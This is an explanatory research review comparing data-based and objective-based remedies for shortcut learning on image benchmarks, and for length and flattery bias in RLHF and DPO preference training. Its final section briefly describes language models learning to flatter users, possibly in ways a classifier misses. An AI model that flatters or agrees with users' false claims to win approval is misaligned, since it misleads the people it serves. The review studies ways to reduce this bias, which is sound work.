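In this comparison, balancing the data made the irrelevant feature much harder to extract, as the explanation predicts. The two companion methods, which change the objective instead, barely affected how easily it could be extracted, so these methods can leave a feature in place even when it isn't necessary. Neither approach removed the necessary feature, and the previous results suggest that it should stay.

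Some penalties make shortcuts harder to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirmed on three datasets that several earlier methods made shortcuts easier to extract, and introduced a contrastive method that reduced this effect. Shortcut information left in the model matters most if developers later retrain the final layer on data where the shortcut holds, because the new layer could start using the shortcut again.

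### Labels for training and tuning

Unlike group DRO, many methods do not need group labels for training, but they still use them to choose their settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore classes Just Train Twice, Correct-N-Contrast and EIIL as supervised by validation group labels, along with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* used worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every model it compared. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how well the methods would work without group labels. The earlier results for Just Train Twice show how much difference those labels can make.

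A few newer results are more encouraging. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds with validation group labels and 89.3% without them. With the labels, about 60 reference examples were enough to reach 89.8%. However, the Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds, and someone had to know the shortcut to balance them. The paper limits its claim to cases where the validation data resemble the test data.

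Developers without group labels can also choose settings by accuracy on the worst class, as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does. This needs only the ordinary class labels and can reveal a shortcut that harms one class more than another. It would not reveal the grass rule in the set of 200 photographs, because that rule is right on 90% of the cows and 90% of the camels.

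Even correct group labels are of limited use when counterexamples are rare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on small image datasets, most of which had 1,000 images for training and validation. The rarest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. If one model is right on 80% of such a group and another on 60%, with independent errors, the better model would score higher on the two validation images only 46% of the time, and the models would tie 39% of the time.

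Delzer and Bender also tried to get the group labels automatically, by clustering maps of which pixels influenced the network's answers. This failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. In some of the others, a method did better with the imperfect automatic labels than with the true ones. They attribute this to unreliable model selection with so few validation images.

One method in the study adds data without needing group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the classifier was responding to a shortcut, and the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. The method can work even when the original data have no counterexamples to the shortcut. It needed more computing than any other method in the study, and an expert would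 have to judge about 4,000 altered images for each 1,000-image dataset. Delzer and Bender instead used a classifier trained on balanced data.

Checking edited images matters because a few bad ones can undo the benefit. In the bird photographs with two shortcuts, Alavi sometimes replaced the bird with a bird from the other class but kept the old label. When 5% of the edits had this error and only the background was random, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A penalty can make such errors more damaging. With 10% wrong edits, worst-group accuracy was 96.9% when the network trained on the edited images without a penalty, and 85.9% when the objective also penalised it for changing its prediction after an edit.

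## Which strategy does better when both are tested on the same problem?

Neither strategy does better consistently. On the standard datasets, balancing the groups usually does about as well as using a special training objective. In a 2026 comparison on small datasets, generated counterexamples did better on average than a shortcut penalty, but the data method had more outside help. Most comparisons keep the dataset fixed and vary only the training method, so they don't show whether developers should spend money on new examples or on group labels.

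### Ordinary training with careful tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including IRM, group DRO and domain-adversarial training. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Researchers train a model on all the environments but one, then test it on the one left out. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the special methods and scored higher than it had in any earlier paper.

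The result depends on how researchers choose the training settings. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes the strictest of DomainBed's three rules for choosing them. With four training environments, for example, researchers train four models, each on three of the environments, and check each model on the remaining one. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training under each rule.

| How researchers chose the settings | Average over seven datasets | Coloured digits |
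|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Leaving out each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 58.5% |

Changing the rule alone shifts the average by five points, mostly because of the coloured digits. A published gain of a point or two therefore means little unless both methods used the same rule.

DomainBed trained every method on the same varied environments. The results suggest that special objectives added little to varied data, but they don't measure the effect of adding more data.

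### Balancing the groups

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test on four datasets with known shortcuts. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. One of their methods balances the groups by discarding examples.

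| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting the groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding to balance the groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

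Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Discarding data was also faster, taking about 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

Unlike the other datasets, MultiNLI has few training examples (only 7%) that contain the negation words that act as the shortcut. Discarding examples to balance its six groups would keep about 4% of the data to remove a cue that rarely matters. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO does better there because it can reweight the groups without balancing them exactly.

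The scores for ordinary training are much higher than the 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard settings in 2019. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) blame the low scores in earlier work on the failure to stop training early and to randomly alter the training images. In their own runs, ordinary training scored between 65.7% and 80.1% on Waterbirds.

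That tuning relied on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, ordinary training's average across the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9%. Labelling the validation set by group therefore added 15.6 points, and labelling the training set as well and using group DRO added another 7. A developer who can label only a few examples by group should probably start with the validation set.

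Throwing away data reduces the memorisation described earlier, and it can also keep the decision boundary from shifting towards a smaller group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves this for widest-margin linear classifiers on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are fairly common. In such data, a large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the boundary into the small group's region. Making the groups the same size removes the imbalance.

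### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed an even cheaper use of balanced data. The method, also called deep feature reweighting, works like this:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full, skewed dataset.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, some of which might respond to the animal and some to the ground.
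3. Assemble a small set with equally many images from every group, preferably images that the network has not trained on.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes the less useful ones to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on several random balanced sets and average the weights.

In the cow example, the original last layer gives a large weight to the numbers that respond to grass. In the balanced set, grass no longer predicts the animal, so using those numbers no longer helps the new layer identify it. The objective is close to that of ordinary training, and the improvement comes from the balanced data.

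On Waterbirds, Joshi, Yang and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 90.6% for last-layer retraining and 85.7% for group DRO. The comparison gives last-layer retraining an advantage, because it trains on the group-labelled validation images, which the other methods use only to choose settings. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to shortcuts.

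### How much of the result comes from pretraining

Last-layer retraining works only if the frozen network already represents the core feature. On Waterbirds, that representation comes largely from pretraining on ImageNet. Joshi, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks that started from random weights. They also built a larger dataset, SpuCoAnimals, from 42,000 ImageNet photographs. Its shortcuts are water or land behind birds, and indoor or outdoor scenes behind small and large dogs.

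| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.1% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| Balancing the groups | 88.1% | 50.6% | 41.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% | 50.8% | 42.6% |

Without pretraining, no method in the table scores meaningfully above the 50% expected from guessing on Waterbirds. Even exact balancing fails, because fewer than 5,000 images are too few to learn what distinguishes a waterbird. Scores on the pretrained version therefore partly measure how well a method picks out features that the network learned from more than a million other photographs, so the methods compared there already rely heavily on added data.

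SpuCoAnimals is large enough to train on from scratch, and balancing did better than group DRO there too. Randomly altering the images as well raised balancing's score to 49.1%, the best result on the dataset. Joshi, Yang and colleagues suggest that rare examples appear so often in balanced batches that the network soon fits them. The common groups then have a higher loss, so group DRO shifts weight back towards them, which restores the shortcut.

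They also tried to reproduce Correct-N-Contrast and got scores substantially different from the published ones, a discrepancy they could not resolve.

### Generated counterexamples against a penalty

Delzer and Bender's 2026 study of small image datasets is the most direct recent comparison between adding data and penalising shortcuts. They added data through counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which an expert checks altered images before they join the training set.

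The penalty method, RR-ClArC, first finds a direction $v$ in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut. For cows, this could be the difference between the average representation of cows on sand and that of cows on grass. It then fine-tunes the network with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the representation and $f(a)$ the output. If the output is $2 \times \text{animal} + 3 \times \text{ground}$ and $v$ points along the ground, the squared term is 9. It falls to zero once the ground no longer affects the output.

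A related method, P-ClArC, removes the same direction from the representation. The table averages results over the study's nine dataset versions. Every method that needs group labels uses the true ones.

| Method | Type of remedy | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Balanced data | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Worst-group objective | 71.3% | 48.4% |
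| P-ClArC | Edited representation | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Shortcut penalty | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Generated counterexamples | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. It beat the penalty most clearly, by 94.5% to 79.6%, on simple artificial images in which the classifier had to judge the brightness of a square and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Worst-group accuracy was much more evenly split, with CFKD ahead on four versions, the penalty ahead on four, and one tie.

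On one version of a dataset of tissue images from two hospitals, neither method improved on the uncorrected network's average of about 75%, while last-layer retraining reached 81.8%. CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why.

#### Whether that comparison was fair

CFKD, the data method, had advantages that the overall scores don't reflect. The classifier that stood in for the expert was trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. A real expert would have to make about four times as many judgements as labelling the shortcut in every original image would require. Both researchers had also worked on CFKD before, and Bender helped invent it.

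The comparison was unusually hard for last-layer retraining. Delzer and Bender gave every method the same starting network and training data, so they had no held-back images for retraining. On eight of the nine versions, last-layer retraining used only 32 balanced images, all from the original training set. The network could usually classify these perfectly before retraining, so there was almost no error left to correct. Group DRO had a similar disadvantage because it started from the same already trained network.

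The tiny validation sets hurt the penalty method, RR-ClArC, the most because it has many settings, and small changes to them can greatly alter its results. With automatically generated group labels, its average on a dataset of ovarian follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. The ranking therefore applies when data is scarce and validation sets are poor, and it might change with enough images to tune the penalty properly.

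### Choosing which data to keep

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether a better choice of training examples is enough. They selected subsets from ten datasets and trained ordinary classifiers on them. To measure how strongly a shortcut $a$ goes with a label $y$ in a subset, they used

$$\max_{y,a}\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)}.$$

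In the set of 200 photographs, 90% of the cows but only 50% of all the animals are on grass, so the value is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, compared with 1 in a balanced set.

With 40% of the data, a group-balanced random subset gave higher worst-group accuracy than a plain random subset on seven of the ten datasets. On Waterbirds, the balanced subset scored 83.3%, compared with 58.2% for the plain one. The balanced subset did worse on MultiNLI, CivilComments and a dataset of objects in different settings.

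Developers without group labels can try keeping the examples that are hardest for a preliminary network, since these are often counterexamples to the shortcut. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 74.6%. On CelebA it lowered worst-group accuracy to 38.3%, compared with 58.9% for a random subset and 79.0% for the easiest examples.

Training on subsets with a weaker shortcut did not reliably make classifiers more robust. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group, classifiers trained on the hardest examples did no better than those trained on random ones, and sometimes did worse. The hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual images, which can dominate a small subset. For a team buying counterexamples, quality therefore matters as well as number.

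### Working with fifty labels

Labels for the shortcut can do much to reduce a pretrained network's reliance on it. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the classifier's internal representation using more units, only a few of which are active for any image. They then use labelled images to find the 1% of units that correlate most with the shortcut, set these to zero, and pass the reconstructed representation to the classifier's original last layer. They do not add training images or retrain the classifier.

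One method used 50 labelled images from a single class, half with the shortcut and half without. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages appear mostly beside benign ones, it raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.3%. Last-layer retraining reached only 20.6% with 25 images from each of the four groups, twice as many labels in total. With 200 from each group, it reached 73.0%.

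On Waterbirds, the method raised the ResNet-50's score from 67.9% to 81.8%. With AlexNet, an older and simpler network, it reached 45.6%, compared with 58.4% for last-layer retraining. The method seems to depend on whether the network's features separate cleanly into shortcut and core features.

The 50 labels also don't include a balanced validation set of 800 labelled images. Ahsan and colleagues argue that developers could do without this set because accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of settings for the share of units to silence. But they had the set for their experiments, so a developer with only 50 labels can't be sure of the same results.

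### Whether the benchmarks agree

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reanalysed the scores of many methods from *Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023). Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. Across all the methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

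Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank methods similarly. To judge how similar two benchmarks are, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the shortcut:

$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

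A high $K$ means a model trained with reweighted groups predicts the worst group's labels much better than an ordinary model does. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. For NICO++ it is −0.47, so the shortcut is probably not the main reason models fail there, and a method designed to remove shortcuts would have little to correct.

An experiment by Joshi, Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They put coloured patches behind handwritten digits and varied the patches' size. With a large patch, worst-group accuracy was 0% for ordinary training and 76.8% for balancing. With a small patch, ordinary training reached 97.0%, slightly more than balancing, group DRO or Just Train Twice.

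MultiNLI does not meet Bell and colleagues' third requirement, because its agreement with other benchmarks has almost no relation to how similar they are. That weakens the case for group DRO, since MultiNLI was the dataset on which it clearly beat balancing. Group DRO came first when Bell and colleagues averaged over all the benchmarks, but resampling came first when they included only those that met their requirements. Resampling, which balances the groups by drawing from them equally often, beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, but never by more than 4.1 points.

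They suggest that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. On six of the eight datasets they tested, this worked better than choosing the method with the best overall average. Calculating $K$ requires group labels, so developers without them can't use this advice.

#### Why most benchmarks have one known shortcut

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough labelled test images of every group, and the number of groups doubles with each two-valued shortcut. Benchmarks with a single shortcut need fewer labelled images, but they favour methods that target one named feature. The Whac-A-Mole study found that such methods can increase reliance on a second shortcut, which a benchmark with one shortcut can't detect.

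Most benchmarks also have cleaner labels than real data. Joshi, Yang and colleagues found that, when the coloured patches were large, mislabelling 0.1% of the digits reduced worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9% for group DRO and from 76.8% to 64.2% for balancing. A mislabelled example from a common group looks like a counterexample, so both methods give it extra influence.

### A test with equal budgets

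None of these studies compares the two strategies on the same budget. Benchmarks make that difficult because their datasets are fixed so that researchers can compare training methods. A team that added new photographs would no longer be solving the same problem. Group labels usually come with the dataset, so they appear to cost nothing. New photographs have no standard price, since a photograph of a cow on a beach costs much less to get than one of a rare disease in an unusual patient.

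Which strategy does better depends heavily on price. Suppose two teams each start with $500 and 10,000 photographs of cows and camels, including 500 counterexamples. If recording the ground in a photograph costs five cents, one team can label the whole set and apply a strong penalty. In the earlier least-squares example, that gives about 84% accuracy on counterexamples.

If a new counterexample costs two dollars, the other team can buy 250, which raises the share of counterexamples in its data from 5% to 7%. The same calculation then gives about 2% accuracy on them. If new counterexamples also cost five cents, the team can buy 9,000 for $450, balance the data fully and reach the same 84%. Least squares exaggerates these differences, but the relative price would matter for real networks too.

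A fair test could work as follows:

1. Both teams get the same photographs, the same pretrained network and the same number of training runs. The organisers tell both teams that the ground is a shortcut.
2. Each team gets the same amount of money. One buys photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, and the other pays people to record the ground in the existing photographs. Any labels for the validation set come out of the same budget, because they affect the results so much.
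3. The organisers choose two further shortcuts, such as the time of day and the camera angle, and check that both predict the animal in the original photographs. They record these only in the test set and tell neither team.
4. The organisers report worst-group accuracy separately for the ground and for the hidden shortcuts, along with average accuracy on the original mix of photographs.
5. They repeat the test with several budgets and prices. A third team spends its money on more photographs of the original kind, as a control.

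With three two-valued shortcuts and two classes, the test set has 16 groups, so 100 photographs of each would take 1,600 in all.

The scores on the hidden shortcuts would be the most informative. Penalising the network for using the ground gives it no reason to ignore the time of day, and may make it rely on the time of day more. New photographs could weaken both shortcuts, but only if the photographers happen to vary the time of day as well. If they took every picture of a cow on sand at noon, the new data would strengthen the hidden shortcut.

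## Does more preference data stop a language model favouring length and flattery?

More preference data of the same kind does not stop a language model favouring long or flattering answers, because a larger sample has the same bias. Adding pairs in which length does not predict the winner can help, and so can a training objective that does not reward length. Researchers have tested both remedies for length on real preference data. They have tested the newer methods mostly on artificial shortcuts, and no experiment on those methods measured flattery directly.

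Each item of preference data has a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

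$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the starting model assigns to it, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The margin $m$ measures how strongly training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer.

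Length is an easy shortcut for either method. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer answer won 80% of comparisons, a reward model could be 80% accurate just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In their own training data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. Agreement with the user becomes a shortcut in the same way if people tend to prefer answers that confirm their views.

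A slight length bias in preference data can make a model's answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a dialogue dataset in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

### How training puts weight on the shortcut

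*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its core and shortcut features.

With one feature of each kind, the result is short enough to work out by hand. For every pair, let $c$ be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and $s$ the winner's length minus the loser's, both scaled so that their squares average 1. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the averages of $c$ and $s$, and $\rho$ the average of $cs$. As long as the margins stay small, training settles on weights that satisfy

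$$w_c + \rho\,w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\,w_c + w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu_s,$$

which gives the weight on length as

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A model can learn to put weight on length in two ways. The first is through mean bias, which occurs when the preferred responses are longer on average. If $\mu_s = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0$, the weight is 0.1 in units of $2/\beta$, and DPO starts learning it at the first step.

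The second channel is leakage, which occurs when length is correlated with quality. Suppose $\mu_c = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.2$, but winners are no longer than losers on average. The best fit then gives length a weight of about $-0.04$, because longer answers tend to be better in these data but don't win more often. If $\mu_s = 0.1$ instead, with the same $\mu_c$ and $\rho$, the weight on length is 0.0625, a third of the 0.1875 on quality.

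Moya and colleagues proved that the shortcut's weight is nonzero unless the two effects cancel, which in this example they do at $\mu_s = 0.04$. The effects cancel whenever people judge only quality, the model's features capture quality exactly, and length is a multiple of quality plus unrelated noise. Length then adds no information about which response people prefer, much as in the case that Bombari and Mondelli studied. Real models measure quality imperfectly, and people often do reward length, so some weight on length is likely to remain.

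### The error that more data cannot remove

Moya and colleagues then compared the trained model with the best possible model for the conditions in which developers use it. They split the shortfall into two parts, one of which is the estimation error that comes from a limited sample. Their bound on this error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of preference pairs, so four times as many pairs roughly halve the bound.

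The shift part is the shortfall that would remain with unlimited training data. If only the shortcut's behaviour changes between training and use, the resulting change in the average log-probability of the right choice is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,w_s\left(\mu_s^{\text{use}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}\right).$$

The number of pairs does not appear in this expression. The change is zero if length keeps the same relation to the winner, and negative if length had a positive weight and winners are now shorter than before.

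### Adding ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training. Developers collect pairs of equally good answers that differ in the shortcut, such as a short and a long explanation. They randomly label one answer in each pair the winner and mix these ties in with the ordinary pairs. The DPO loss does not change.

Random labels may seem useless, but the model loses more when it is confidently wrong than it gains when it is confidently right. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

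$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right] \approx \ln 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The approximation holds for small margins. The exact loss rises from 0.69 at $m = 0$ to 1.13 at $m = 2$, so training pushes the margin towards zero. Because the two answers are equally good, quality contributes nothing to the margin, and training can shrink it only by putting less weight on the shortcut.

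This is why tie training counts both as added data and as a shortcut penalty. If the two answers differ in length by $d$, the margin is $\beta w_s d$, and the tie adds $\beta^2 w_s^2 d^2/8$ to the loss. This term is a squared penalty on the shortcut's weight, like the $10w_s^2$ in the cow and camel example. Developers only add examples, and averaging the loss over them produces the penalty. They don't need a formula for the shortcut, because the penalty covers every feature that differs between the tied answers.

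Moya and colleagues also derived a bound on the remaining weight. Let $a$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and $q$ the variance of the shortcut difference in the ties divided by its variance in the ordinary pairs. If each shortcut varies by the same amount and independently of the others, tie training shrinks their combined weight to at most

$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,q}$$

of its former size. With $a = 0.75$ and $q = 5$, this is $0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375$. With the same number of ties but $q = 1$, it is only 0.75, so ties with a large contrast in the shortcut do much more.

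In the example with quality and length, these ties would cut the weight on length from 0.0625 to about 0.023 and raise the weight on quality from 0.1875 to about 0.195. That is close to the 0.2 quality would have if the model had no access to length.

### Tests on a small network and on hotel recommendations

The theory assumes small margins and fixed features, so Moya and colleagues also tested a neural network that violates both assumptions. They passed the core and shortcut features through a fixed random network, so the trained network received only a scrambled mixture of them. Accuracy on test data with the shortcut reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. The ties made little visible difference in the smallest training sets, where estimation error was still large.

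The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, fine-tuned to choose the better of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, were shortcuts that correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs.

| Training data | Shortcuts as in training | Shortcuts unrelated to quality | Shortcuts reversed |
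|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties trained on more pairs in total, but this is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs and the high-contrast ones did ten points better when the shortcuts were reversed. In a separate test, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the total improvement. Unexpectedly, the model with high-contrast ties did better when the shortcuts were reversed than when they were unrelated to quality. A model that still relied slightly on the shortcuts should do worst when they are reversed.

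### Whether anyone can find true ties

One critic objected that tie training seems like cheating, because it only changes the dataset to weaken the correlation between the shortcut and winning. The researchers accept that it changes the dataset but argue that this change is unusually easy to make. Annotators only have to say that two answers are about equally good, and the random labels break the correlation. Ordinary counterexamples, such as a short answer that beats a long but worse one, reduce the model's weight on the shortcut faster per pair. But developers have to name the shortcut to build counterexamples, and too many could make the model averse to length, whereas ties stop having an effect once the weight reaches zero.

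The harder objection is that nobody observes true quality. Judges see only how good an answer looks, which may itself depend on length or flattery. Suppose a quick impression correlates at 0.8 with true quality and a careful assessment at 0.95. Developers could use the careful assessment to find ties, and so reduce the model's reliance on features that impress a hurried judge. The researchers agree that tie training can't make a model track true quality better than the careful assessment does.

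A biased judge would limit the benefit. If the judge treats 100 extra words as worth one point of quality, it will rate an answer that is 100 words longer and one point worse as equal to the shorter one. Training the model to be indifferent between the two teaches it to trade quality for length at the same rate, instead of removing the weight on length.

Flattery raises a further difficulty because an answer that agrees with a user's false claim is worse than one that doesn't, so the two are not a tie. Developers could instead create ties by varying the praise and keeping the substance fixed, but this would cover only part of the problem. Moya and colleagues leave building ties at scale and testing on natural preference data as open problems.

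### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties teach a model much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from the observation that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between its two answers. Their cheaper method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Make candidate ties by changing the shortcut in winning answers, for example by removing every emoji.
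3. Calculate the trained model's margin on each candidate and keep those with the largest margins, whichever answer they favour.
4. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties, with random labels on the ties.

Under a simplified model of how ties vary, and assuming each tie has only a small effect on training, a tie's expected benefit is provably proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

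They tested the method on hotel recommendations and on a task in which the safer of two answers was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. When the shortcuts were reversed, accuracy with 500 selected ties was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on the emoji task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A method that needs more computation, because it estimates each tie's effect from the curvature of the loss, did about as well on hotels and worse on the emoji task.

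In these experiments the researchers knew the shortcut and could edit it without affecting quality. With natural ties, a large margin might instead mean that one answer is better, so the selection could favour pairs that annotators had misjudged. Dharmasiri and colleagues had a similar problem with mislabelled images.

### Penalising length directly

Length is easy to measure, so developers can also put it in the objective. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward that the model tries to maximise. In DPO, this changes the loss to

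$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training the margin is zero, so the value inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the pair's influence on the model falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, its influence rises to 0.73. The length term works like the companion model in the earlier method for text classifiers.

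Park and colleagues tested a length penalty on dialogue and on summaries of online posts. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred ones in the data. The penalty greatly shortened the answers without a statistically significant change in win rate. At the same average answer length, models trained with the penalty won more often than models kept short by a larger $\beta$, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The result is more convincing because GPT-4 itself tends to favour long answers.

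In the same analysis, the reward implied by the DPO model had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in that reward on the model's own answers. Developers who check only held-back preference pairs could therefore miss that a model's behaviour depends heavily on length.

Park and colleagues note that the method needs an explicit penalty function, so it may not suit other shortcuts. Flattery has no equivalent of a token count, so developers would need a classifier to score it. A language model might then learn to flatter in ways the classifier misses.

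### Swapping answers between prompts

Liu and colleagues change the data without needing a list of shortcuts. Their method, also called RRM, reuses answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the given prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts count as a tie. If the prompt is about tax, a long answer about cooking loses to an answer written for that prompt, so the reward model has to use the prompt. The new pairs also balance length, formatting and stock phrases between winners and losers.

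The researchers started with 700,000 pairs and added the new examples that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong, for a total of 2.4 million. They then used each reward model to choose training pairs for a language model, and compared its answers with GPT-4's. The table includes ODIN, a method that changes the objective by training a reward model with two outputs, one that follows length and another that measures quality and must be uncorrelated with length.

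| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

This is a rare comparison of the two strategies on the same problem. Added data did somewhat better on both win rates, while the objective produced the shortest answers and scored slightly higher on a separate conversation test (8.39 to 8.31). RRM used more than three times as many training pairs as the original dataset. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found its approach effective.

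The ties contributed less than a point, and on the conversation test RRM scored slightly higher without them. Both answers in each tie were off-topic, so this is weak evidence about pairs of good answers. RRM also lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%, although its average across four types of question rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

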